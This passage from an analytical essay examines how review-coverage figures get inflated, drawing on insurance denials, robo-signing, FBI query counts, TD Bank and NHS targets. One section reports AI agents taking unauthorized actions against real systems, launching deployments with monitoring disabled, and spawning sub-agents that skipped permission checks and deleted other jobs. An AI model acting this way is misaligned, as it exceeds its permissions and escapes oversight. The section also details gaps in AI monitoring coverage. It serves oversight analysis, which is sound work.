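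Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that Cigna members asked a California federal court on October 30 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. This appears to be the same case.

### Affidavits signed by the thousand

Batch sign-off can happen without sophisticated software. During the US foreclosure crisis, mortgage companies had to give courts sworn statements about each borrower's debt, in which an employee claimed personal knowledge of the facts. In 2010 it emerged that some employees had been signing these statements in bulk, a practice that became known as "robo-signing". One team leader at GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, roughly one for every minute of a normal working month.

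The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators examined 14 mortgage companies for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). They found that affidavit signers often had not checked the documents themselves. They also found that the borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their payments, so the debts were mostly real. But a court that accepts an affidavit relies on somebody having checked the documents, and in many of these cases nobody could confirm that the signer had.

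### Laws that require a decision on each denial

Some US states have responded to automated insurance denials by requiring individual review. California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, forbids software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

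Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, comes even closer to banning batch sign-offs. It requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Both laws make it harder to defend one click that covers 50 patients. But neither sets a minimum review time, a maximum number of cases per hour, or a standard for proving that the doctor considered the file. An insurer could replace its batch screen with 50 separate screens, each showing a summary and a "deny" button. A doctor who spent three seconds on each would make 50 individual decisions in two and a half minutes. A regulator might well say that this is not independent judgment, but would have to argue about what the words mean, because the laws do not specify what a review involves.

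Lawmakers have some reason not to set a minimum review time. A doctor can rightly reject a duplicate request in seconds but may need an hour for one involving a rare disease, and a five-minute rule would suit neither. The simplest remedy is probably to record which documents the doctor opened, which shows more than a signature does without setting a minimum time.

### When one approval can reasonably cover many items

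One approval for a whole batch is reasonable if every item comes from a single rule that somebody has verified, and if somebody also inspects a random sample of the results. For example, when a company changes its name and a script corrects it in 10,000 files, reading every correction would waste an engineer's time.

For example, in *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), the engineer Hyrum Wright describes how the company replaced an outdated component that appeared more than 500,000 times in its code. At the peak, engineers submitted more than 700 separate changes a day, touching more than 15,000 files. At one minute per file, reading them all would have taken 250 hours a day.

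Google's tools divide such a change into pieces and test each piece separately. Many of the pieces then go to a "global approver", an engineer authorized to approve changes anywhere in the shared code. The approver knows the programming language or library involved and discusses with the author what the changes should look like and how they might fail. Software compares each piece with the expected pattern and approves those that match. The approver examines the unusual ones by hand.

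This is much better than clicking "approve all" on a list of titles, because a knowledgeable person has considered the rule, and the tests and pattern check cover every piece. One weakness is that the unusual pieces are not a random sample. If the expected pattern is wrong in some situations, the faulty pieces will match it and no one will look at them. Inspecting some matching pieces at random would give the approver a chance to notice the error.

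AI-produced work often fails the single-rule condition, even when it seems to meet it. If an engineer asks an AI agent to update 40 files, the agent may treat each file a little differently, so the engineer learns little about the results by checking the instruction. It is safer to have the agent write a script that makes all 40 updates, because the engineer can then read the script, which is a single rule. The 40 items in the example team's batch don't meet the condition either way, because they come from different tasks.

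A doctor could carefully check the common set of rules behind PxDx's denials and still not know whether a patient needed the test, which is what the doctor was supposed to decide. The software established only that a diagnosis code was not on a list, and the need for a test can depend on facts in the patient's file. Someone would have to read a random sample of files to learn how often a mismatch meant unnecessary care. Neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's summary for the court mentions such a sample.

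### How much a clean sample can support

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling, in which inspectors check some items from a batch and use the results to accept or reject all of it. The arithmetic is simple for a large batch. If a share p of the items is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of a batch is defective, the chance that a sample of 59 items contains no defects is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, and it is lower if more of the batch is defective. An inspector who draws 59 items and finds no defects can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the defect rate is below about 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance is then 5.1%.

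A stricter limit takes a much larger sample.

| Defect rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Sample needed, with no defects found | Defects that could remain in a batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | almost 500 |
| 1% | 299 | almost 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | almost 10 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of a large batch, so sampling is very efficient for 10,000 automated corrections. It saves far less work on small batches. In the example team's batch of 40 items, a 5% defect rate would mean two bad items. To rule that out with the same confidence, the team would need to inspect 31 items and find no defects, so it might as well read the other nine.

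The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize every defect. If they catch only 60% of defects, a clean sample of 59 items supports a defect rate below about 8%, not 5%. Inspectors should therefore take the time to review each sampled item properly, which is feasible because the sample is small.

Someone other than the author or the AI system should draw the sample at random once the batch is complete. If one of the 59 items is defective, the inspector can't replace it with another, and the upper limit on the defect rate rises to about 7.8%. Because the same rule produced every item, it is usually better to stop, find out why the rule failed, and start again with a new sample.

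Whether a 5% defect rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a defect does. For misspelled comments in code, it may be fine. At ten minutes each, a doctor could read 59 of Cigna's 300,000 denied claims in about ten hours, and would learn far more about the accuracy of the denials than from 100 hours of signing them. But even if all 59 denials were correct, almost 15,000 of the others could still be wrong, each affecting a patient who may never appeal. This is a good reason for the law to require an individual decision on each denial, whatever the results of a sample.

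When sampling is appropriate, the organization should report what people inspected. For a batch of 10,000, it would report that people inspected 59 items (0.59% coverage) and found no defects, and that an engineer checked the rule. Reporting all 10,000 as reviewed would hide that the quality of the other 9,941 was inferred from the sample and the rule check. A coverage target rewards this misreporting, because a team that reports 59 inspected items scores far below a team that clicked "approve all" without inspecting any.

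## Leaving categories of work out of the total

Excluding work raises coverage by lowering N, the population, whereas a batch sign-off raises R, the credited reviews. Nobody has to sign off the excluded items. If the example team calls the 50 small items that nobody read "routine" and drops them from the total, coverage rises from 40/100 to 40/50, or 80%. Schools have improved their average results in much the same way, by removing weaker pupils from tests.

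An exclusion can't be detected from the reviews themselves. Splitting and batch sign-off both cut the average time per credited item, but after an exclusion the average is still 30 minutes, because the team credits the same 40 reviews as before. An auditor could check every one of them and find nothing wrong. The only sign is that N has halved in a week when the team produced as much as usual.

### How much a team has to leave out

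If a team leaves out x unreviewed items, its coverage becomes

R / (N − x)

A team that has reviewed R of its N items has to leave N − R/T unreviewed items out of the total to reach a target T. For the example team, that means leaving out 50 items for a target of 80%, 58 for 95%, and 60 for 100%.

In practice, an exclusion usually removes a whole category of work, which may include some reviewed items. Dropping a category raises coverage only if people reviewed a smaller share of it than of the work as a whole.

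| What the team leaves out | Items remaining | Items reviewed | Coverage by items | Coverage by lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 40% | 48.75% |
| All 80 small items | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| The 50 unread small items | 50 | 40 | 80% | 52% |
| 10 unread large and 40 unread small items | 50 | 40 | 80% | 97.5% |
| All 60 unread items | 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

If "routine" means "small", the team should drop all 80 small items, and its coverage is then only 50%. It gets to 80% by dropping only the unread small items and keeping the 30 that somebody happened to read. A team could do this without noticing. For example, if review is optional for small changes, the monthly report might leave out any change that "didn't need a review and didn't get one". The total would then include every reviewed change but leave out most of the unreviewed ones.

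An exemption can also leave more work out of the total each year, even if the rule doesn't change. Suppose AI agents come to produce 500 unread routine items a week instead of 50, and everything else stays the same. The team still reports 40/50, or 80%, but people now review 40 of 550 items, or about 7%.

### How work drops out of the count

Many exemptions start with a type of file. Exempting generated files is the easiest to defend, since a program produces them from other files that a person can review. Exempting configuration files is harder to defend because, although they are short and repetitive, one changed line can switch off a permission check for every customer.

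Other exemptions depend on who submitted the work. Teams often exclude work from automated accounts because, for years, most of these accounts did small jobs such as updating a version number. An AI agent that writes whole features may submit them from the same kind of account. If nobody revisits the exemption, the coverage figure will leave out the work that most needs human review.

Organizations also count only work that passes through certain tools. A company may count pull requests in its main code repository and miss the commands that agents run directly on its servers.

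A narrow definition of the activity is harder to spot than a list of exemptions, because it leaves work out without anyone having to exempt it. If the total includes only "code changes", for example, it leaves out an agent's edits to customer records in a live database.

### Searches that the FBI did not count as queries

A well-documented exclusion of this kind comes from surveillance oversight. It involves searches done by people rather than AI, but the counting works the same way. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their calls and messages with Americans. When an FBI agent searches this data using a term tied to an American, such as a name or an email address, the search is called a "U.S. person query".

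The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 requires a supervisor or attorney to approve each of the FBI's U.S. person queries beforehand. It also requires the Justice Department to audit them within 180 days, which amounts to a 100% coverage target. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes the audit duty as covering every query "that the FBI identifies as a U.S. person query". The FBI therefore helps determine which queries are audited.

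In August 2024, the department's National Security Division, which carries out these audits, learned that the FBI had a search tool with an "advanced filter function". Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains that an agent retrieving a foreign target's communications could open a list of the people in contact with that target, select one, and read that person's communications. If the person was American, this did the same thing as a U.S. person query. But the FBI did not treat these selections as queries, so it did not count them, and nobody audited them. The division acknowledged that agents had probably also skipped the required approvals and written reasons.

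The only explanation Just Security relays from the government is that the FBI had not classed these searches as queries. That may have been an honest view, since picking a name from a list can feel like sorting results already on the screen. The division informed the court that supervises Section 702 and then spent several months considering whether the searches were queries. The tool stayed available until early 2025.

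The published counts cover the same period.

| Year | U.S. person queries reported | What affects the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Other accounts put the total number of searches at around 200,000 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Approximates the number of people searched for, which is lower than the number of searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Leaves out searches made with the filter tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Leaves out such searches until the FBI disabled the tool |

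These figures come from the government fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (March 2026), which highlights a 94% drop in searches between 2022 and 2025. Its 2022 figure probably uses the newer counting method, which would make that comparison fairer than one with the 3.4 million searches first reported for 2021.

The fact sheet also reports that auditors reviewed 100% of U.S. person queries, with a compliance rate of 98.9%. It applies the compliance rate only to "FBI-identified" queries but doesn't qualify the 100% in the same way. It also doesn't mention the filter tool, whose searches were not audited. The 100% is probably correct for the queries the FBI identified. DOJ OIG found that two separate offices were each reviewing all of these recorded queries, and suggested that this might be a waste of effort.

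If agents made X additional filter searches for Americans in 2024, counted the same way as the others, the true audit rate was

5,518 / (5,518 + X)

That would be 50% if X were also 5,518. Nobody has published X, and it may be impossible to work out. The government corrected the problem by switching the tool off. The division told the court that it "does not presently have access to historical data" showing whether the searches were lawful, and the 2026 fact sheet repeats the original count for 2024.

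The decline seems to have been at least partly real, because FBI and Justice Department staff told DOJ OIG they feared agents were now running too few searches. X would have to be about 51,600 for the 2024 total to match the 2023 count, which may also be too low, since it is unclear how long the FBI had been using the tool. Agents may have moved to the filter because it required no approval, but there is no public evidence of this.

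DOJ OIG concluded from the division's audit reports that the FBI no longer appears to search for Americans improperly on a wide scale. Those reports cannot cover searches that nobody recorded. Just Security argues for a warrant requirement, so it has a reason to stress this gap. The fairest reading seems to be that searches for Americans really did drop by a large but uncertain amount.

The definition may have left the 2025 count incomplete for more than its first few months. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing that also calls for warrants, cites press reports about a classified court opinion from March 2026. According to those reports, the FBI has been using a second, similar filter, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency have similar tools.

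### The transactions that TD Bank did not monitor

TD Bank's exclusions were far larger, and the US Justice Department called them intentional. American banks must watch for signs of money laundering. Software usually screens transactions against warning patterns, and analysts investigate the alerts. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over its anti-money-laundering failures and agreed to pay the department about $1.8 billion.

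In announcing the plea, the department said that the bank's automated monitoring left out all domestic automated clearinghouse transfers (the electronic payments that Americans commonly use for wages and bills), most check activity, and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. The department linked the weak controls to a budget rule that spending should not grow from year to year.

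The analysts' work could have looked excellent. If they had investigated every alert thoroughly, the bank could have reported that people reviewed 100% of alerts, although the software was screening only 8% of the volume. The share of alerts reviewed depends on what the software can see, and a bank that monitors less will find that share easier to keep up. (The prosecution concerned the monitoring itself, and the department did not accuse the bank of publishing an inflated coverage figure.)

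It is unclear how much harm these exclusions did. The department said that three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, but the largest relied on big cash deposits, and staff had missed or ignored many visible signs. Better coverage of checks and transfers would not have fixed that, though it would have given the bank some chance of finding whatever was in the other 92%, which is still hard to estimate.

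### Human review inside AI companies

AI developers review their own systems in a similar way. Software agents do much of the research and engineering, other AI models monitor the agents' transcripts, and people read a few of the transcripts that the monitors flag.

At the research organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, put together several figures that Anthropic had published separately. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. The human share of flagged transcripts is therefore

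50 / 100,000 = 0.05%

Anthropic also reports that the monitors flag roughly one or two transcripts in every thousand. At that rate, 100,000 flags correspond to between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read one in every one to two million.

| Population | Size per week | Read by people | Human coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that the filters pass on to people | about 50 | about 50 | about 100% |
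| Transcripts that the monitors flag | about 100,000 | about 50 | 0.05% |
| All transcripts on the most-used internal platform | 50–100 million | about 50 | 0.0001% or less |
| All internal use of AI agents | not published | not published | unknown |

The same 50 readings can support any of the first three percentages, although the first assumes that people read everything the filters pass on. None of the three is false, but each on its own would give a reader a very different impression.

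The lowest figure is rough. Anthropic published the 50 in its August 2026 risk report and the flag rate in a later publication, so the two may cover different weeks. Anthropic counts the readings in "trajectories" (runs of agent activity) and the flags in transcripts, and these units may not match exactly. The figure also covers only dedicated safety review. When an engineer reads an agent's code before merging it, that is a review of AI work, but it is not among the 50. Pistillo and colleagues specify "dedicated human safety review" in the body of their paper. In their summary, they write more broadly that people review less than 0.01% of "internal AI agent activity", which is easy to misread as covering everything that people check.

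An estimate inferred from OpenAI's reporting is that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories went to people for review. Comparing this with Anthropic's share is almost meaningless, even though it looks 10 to 200 times as high, because the two companies count different units in different populations, and being escalated for review is not quite the same as being read.

### What near-complete monitoring covers

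Anthropic and OpenAI both report that automated monitoring covers nearly everything within a stated scope. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's scope is its "most-used internal platform" and OpenAI's is "most" of the settings where it deploys frontier models.

Anthropic widened the scope of its offline monitoring (checks after the agent has acted) during 2026. Its February risk report listed this monitoring under the heading of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that Anthropic had extended it to "most other forms" of internal agent use involving its frontier models. The wider scope is an improvement, but "most" leaves an unknown share of that use outside it.

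The monitors have also checked some types of traffic much more than others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarizes the rates that Anthropic disclosed.

| Type of internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
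| Impactful actions from common coding tools | Instructions and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Instructions and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Instructions and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anthropic checked only one type in full, and the monitor that checked it could not see the agent's instructions. The table doesn't give the volume of each type, so an overall rate can't be calculated from it. If the types checked at 25% and 0.2% were equally large, their combined rate would be 12.6%, but it would fall to about 2.5% if the second were ten times as large as the first.

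Low review rates matter most where the risky work happens. ai.rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic checked at a rate of 0.2%. In these incidents, Claude models took unauthorized actions against real computer systems while outside evaluators were testing the models. Anthropic says its containment and monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

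None of this is evidence that either company was gaming a coverage figure. Nobody appears to have set them a target for these percentages, and most of what outsiders know about the gaps comes from the companies' own disclosures. The original wording includes the scope limits, but people tend to drop them when they repeat the number, so "near-complete monitoring of our most-used internal platform" becomes "near-complete monitoring".

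An AI agent may be able to take its own work out of the population, a route that banks and police forces never had to consider. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of agents launching deployments with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic's acknowledgment that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". Work that runs unmonitored is missing from both the flags and the total, so the reported rate does not change.

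### Excluded work leaves few records

An organization that stops counting a category often stops recording it too, so it cannot find out later what it missed. The FBI's missing search history is one example. ai.rud.is describes another at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents that were allowed to skip permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletions because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

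From May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback contractors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so suspicious exchanges never reached a reviewer. Anthropic could truthfully have reported that all flagged exchanges in this traffic were reviewed, because there were no flags. It happened to have kept the transcripts and later checked them with another model, which flagged 62 outside deliberate safety testing. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

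Even a careful search can miss incidents if the list of work to be searched is incomplete. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. It scanned every transcript on its list, but the AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts quickly had missed a set. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company's full two-stage sweep covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to be confident that a list is complete.

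### When leaving work out is justified

Some exclusions make a coverage figure more informative. If a program generates 300 files from one original, counting them all would obscure how much of the team's other work was reviewed. Leaving out the 300 is reasonable if people review the original file and the program, and if anyone can rerun the program and get the same result. An AI model's output rarely meets the last condition, since the same instruction can produce different code each time.

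Changes by automated accounts are a harder case. OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that scores the security practices of open-source projects, does not count reviews by bots, including AI systems, as code review. Its documentation has described a scoring rule under which a project loses three points out of ten if changes by bots go unreviewed, and at least seven if changes by people do. Giving automated work less weight in this way seems better than leaving it out. The smaller penalty suits a bot that updates version numbers, but it makes little sense for an AI agent that writes most of a project's code.

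SLSA, a set of security standards for producing software, is more precise about which automation can be exempted. At the highest level of its source track, which covers how organizations manage changes to code, two trusted people must agree to each change. An organization may grant a standing exception to a "trusted robot", which is automation that it has authorized for defined purposes and whose identity and code no one can influence alone.

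A script that copies approved code from one repository to another can pass that test. A general-purpose coding agent normally can't, because whoever writes its instructions strongly influences what it submits. An organization that exempts "bots" should therefore look at what each account can do and who can direct it. The account's label is a poor guide, since "bot" could describe either the script or the agent, and an agent working under an engineer's own login would count as a person.

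Organizations also commonly exempt a category of work because it is lower risk. This is often a good reason, but they should have some evidence that the risk is low, such as the results of reading a random sample from the category. If nobody has ever read any of the items, calling them "routine" is only a guess.

### What an honest exclusion discloses

The example team could report its routine work honestly in two sentences: "People reviewed 40 of this week's 100 items. Our rule does not require review of the 80 small items, and people reviewed 30 of those and 10 of the other 20." Readers can calculate from this that coverage was 40% overall, 50% where the rule requires review, and 37.5% where it does not. The team cannot get 80% by excluding only the 50 small items nobody reviewed, because it has applied its rule to all 80.

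A larger organization should also disclose when the exemption began and what check, if any, replaces human review. It should include the volume of exempt work in every report, since a category that made up 5% of output when it was exempted may make up 60% two years later. As with any change of definition, it should recalculate earlier figures too. These disclosures don't prove that the list of categories is complete, so somebody also has to compare the population with records that the reporting team doesn't control, such as server logs.

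Full disclosure is risky where somebody might exploit the gaps. A bank that published which payments it never screens would help money launderers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version of its August report so that they would not appear in search results or in training data for future models. That precaution is sensible, but an organization in this position can still publish how much of its work falls outside the figure, and show the details to a regulator or an outside auditor in confidence.

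## What earlier targets show about counting under pressure

The Cigna, FBI and TD Bank cases show what an organization can do with a count, but they became known because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often organizations do it. Public services offer better evidence, because governments have tied money and jobs to counts across hundreds of organizations at once, and researchers have compared the reported results with other records.

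### The English star ratings

In 2001, the British government began giving hospital trusts (local organizations in England's National Health Service) a yearly score of zero to three stars. Ambulance trusts followed in 2002. The score combined about 50 targets and indicators but depended most on a few "key targets", many of them for waiting times. Newspapers printed the results. In the first year, 12 hospitals got no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

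Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, argue that governing by targets rests on two assumptions. One is that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole. The other is that organizations won't game the targets much. That requires either that most of them are honest when the targets arrive and stay honest afterwards, or that the measures are so complete that gaming can do little harm. Bevan and Hood doubt that honesty lasts, because managers who report their failures see others gain by hiding theirs.

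A review coverage target needs both assumptions too. A recorded review has to stand for scrutiny, and teams have to leave the counting alone.

### What ambulance and hospital staff changed

Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Each trust decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50% of calls. Trusts also started the clock at different points. A later audit, described in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009), found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category afterwards to suit the time the ambulance took.

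Some staff altered the recorded times. The health regulator, the Commission for Health Improvement, found this by counting how many responses took each length of time. Normally the count falls unevenly as times get longer, with no sudden change at eight minutes. In some trusts, responses piled up just under eight minutes and were scarce just above. The regulator used the number of calls answered in 7:01 to 8:00 minutes to predict the number answered in 8:01 to 9:00, and compared the prediction with the records. It concluded that about a third of trusts had "corrected" late arrivals so that they appeared on time. Another trust had spikes at every full minute, but this was because staff rounded the times they entered by hand.

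Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. The official wait therefore started later, and the ambulances couldn't answer other calls. Hospitals also had to give patients a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and some staff met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

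Waiting lists for planned treatment had similar problems. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff made some of the changes by following an incorrect procedure, but other changes looked deliberate. In five of the nine trusts, the adjustments became known only after pressure from outsiders.

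Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 give the best indication of how common deliberate misreporting was. Auditors found reporting errors at 19 trusts (46%) and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three (7%). An outsider who assumed every wrong figure was deliberate would therefore usually have been mistaken.

Bevan and Hood report that between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed their targets in the studies they reviewed. The range is rough because its two ends come from different activities and different methods of detection. Nobody audited the data systematically, and much of the evidence was found by chance. They call this lack of auditing the "audit hole" and note that a government eager to announce success has little reason to fix it.

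### Four explanations for a target that was met

If a regulator doesn't know which organizations game their figures, a report that a target was met has four possible explanations. The middle column gives examples from English health care, and the right column applies the same distinctions to a team with an 80% coverage target.

| What happened | In health care | In AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Performance is good throughout | Patients wait less and their other care is as good as before | People examine 80% of the work properly, and other checks continue |
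| The measured part improved at the expense of the rest | An eye clinic sees new patients sooner by delaying follow-up appointments | Reviewers reach 80% by giving up their tests of the finished product |
| The organization met the target but defeated its purpose | Family doctors who must see patients within 48 hours refuse to book further ahead | Reviewers approve items without reading them |
| The organization missed the target and the data hide it | Ambulance staff change a late arrival to an on-time one | A team leaves unread items out of the total without saying so |

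The eye clinic shows why checking the reported number may not be enough. A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. An auditor could have confirmed every new patient's waiting time without finding this harm.

### How much of the improvement was real

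The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Three ambulance trusts met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, compared with 26 of 31 in 2004–05.

Surveys of patients suggest that emergency departments became faster, but not as fast as they reported. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, by which time the official figure was 96%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that alone would not obviously explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

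Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services without star ratings. In March 2003, English trusts reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. The figures were 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. All four countries also adopted the eight-minute ambulance target, though Scotland and Northern Ireland set later deadlines, and only England met it. The Welsh service kept missing it, and the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%.

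The regulator estimated that the most dramatic "corrections" to ambulance times added at most 6% to a trust's performance, while reported performance had risen by up to 20%. If both figures came from the same trust, altered times would explain about three-tenths of its gain. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real. But the estimate covers only altered times. They are more troubled by the loose definitions of a category A call and of when the response clock started, and it's hard to say how much those added.

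Comparing countries can also mislead if they count differently. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that Scotland's published waiting lists left out patients who had deferred treatment, patients with low clinical priority, and several other groups. In December 2002, leaving them out cut the count by 28%, from just under 109,000 to just under 79,000. The published figures showed almost nobody in Scotland waiting longer than a year, but with the missing patients added back, Scotland would have failed its own target.

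Propper and colleagues therefore made the comparison in three ways: with the excluded patients on the Scottish lists, without them, and with hospital discharge records from both countries, which show how long each admitted patient had waited. Neither government used discharge records to judge waiting times, so hospitals had little reason to alter them to make waits look shorter. In each comparison, the researchers subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England over the same period after the targets arrived.

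All three comparisons favored England. The share of patients waiting more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more than in Scotland, depending on the source. On the more cautious estimates, that was a reduction of about 20% from the 1997 level, compared with about 35% for waits over nine months and 60% for waits over a year. Adjusting for health spending, staff numbers or population health made the estimates somewhat smaller but did not remove the effect.

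This is strong evidence that the English regime shortened waits. It doesn't separate the effect of the targets from the effect of threatening managers' jobs, and Propper and colleagues did not look for harm elsewhere in the service. Scotland later caught up with England by holding its own managers more firmly to targets, according to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research by his own university, LSE.

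A coverage target could likewise lead people to review more of the work, even if some teams also change how they count, so reported gains may not all come from relabeling.

### Choosing when a trainee counts

Staff in the English cases often had to break or stretch a rule, but American job-training agencies could improve their figures while following the rules. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal program for people who had trouble finding work, agencies could earn bonuses for meeting performance standards. The most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the program. Managers chose that day and could wait up to 90 days after the training ended.

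The manager's best strategy was to record a trainee's exit at once if the trainee already had a job when the training ended, and otherwise to wait and record it on the trainee's first day of work. Trainees who found no job left the program on day 90.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) tested whether managers chose trainees' exit dates to raise the reported employment rate. Courty and Marschke summarize the results in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011). On the day training ended, 47.0% of trainees had jobs, but the reported rate, measured on the exit dates managers chose, was 58.3%. The trainees and their training were the same, so the extra 11.3 percentage points came from choosing when to measure each trainee. Everyone counted as employed did have a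 job on the recorded date.

Managers also chose which year an unemployed trainee would count in. Suppose the standard is 60%, and an agency has recorded 200 exits, 130 of them by people with jobs. Its rate is 65%, so it has some room to spare. If it now records the exits of n unemployed trainees, it still passes as long as

130 / (200 + n) ≥ 0.60

It can therefore add 16 people and hold the rest over until next year. An agency far above the standard can clear its whole backlog. So can an agency far below it, since it has already lost this year's bonus and can start the next year without a backlog. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the records, where unemployed trainees who finished late in the year left the program sooner if their agency was well above or well below the standard.

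A software team could do the same by leaving unreviewed items open until the quarter ends. If it has reviewed 85 of 100 completed items and has a target of 80%, it can mark six of the unreviewed items complete and still report just over 80%. The others stay out of that quarter's total. Unlike a permanent exclusion, this leaves no missing category for an auditor to find, only odd completion dates.

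Manipulating exit dates seems to have harmed trainees. Agencies that did it more raised their trainees' earnings less. That might only mean that badly run agencies were more likely to manipulate their figures. However, agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the program year, and people who trained in June gained less. Courty and Marschke infer that staff spent time on the year-end figures instead of on training. They use "gaming" only for changes that waste resources in this way, and call the rest "accounting manipulation".

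### Changing who counts in schools and hospitals

In 1996–97, Chicago's public schools introduced an accountability policy, and math and reading scores then rose sharply. According to Heckman and colleagues' summary of a 2005 study by the economist Brian Jacob, teachers also placed more pupils in special education, made more pupils repeat a grade, and put less emphasis on science and social studies, which mattered less for the policy.

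School systems have often exempted special education pupils from tests, or left their scores out of a school's results. A school can therefore raise its average by moving weak pupils into special education, without teaching anyone better. But special education also brings extra help, which some of these pupils may have needed for years, so a rise in placements can only suggest that a school is trying to protect its score. A stronger test would compare placement rates for pupils who would lower the school's score with rates for similar pupils whose results wouldn't count.

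Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled people, pays American dialysis clinics partly according to their quality scores, and changes the criteria each year. In *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay*, League, Bertuzzi and colleagues used those changes to separate the effect of the score from other reasons for patients to leave. Patients who would lower their clinic's score were between 14.3% and 71.5% more likely to switch to another clinic, and where they went often suggested that the move was not their own choice. The researchers also found that clinics made more real effort under certain conditions.

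Another study, *Impacts of performance pay for hospitals*, separates real from apparent improvement under a US program that penalizes hospitals when too many patients need to come back soon after treatment. The program was associated with a 5% fall in these readmissions. Better treatment explains 55–60% of the fall, and changes in whom the hospitals admitted explain the other 40–45%. Hospitals became much less likely to admit returning patients who could trigger a penalty, but showed no such change with those who couldn't. Deaths within 30 days also fell overall, although there is some evidence that the patients hospitals turned away suffered harm.

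### How large the effects were

These results measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense, but the table suggests which kinds of change have the largest effect.

| Setting | Change in the count | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| English waiting lists | Deliberate misreporting | 3 of 41 trusts checked |
| English ambulances | Recording late arrivals as punctual | About a third of trusts; at most 6% added to performance |
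| Scottish waiting lists | Leaving out certain groups of patients | 28% of all waiting patients |
| US job training | Choosing each trainee's exit date | Employment rate of 58.3% instead of 47.0% |
| US hospital readmissions | Admitting fewer returning patients | 40–45% of the fall |

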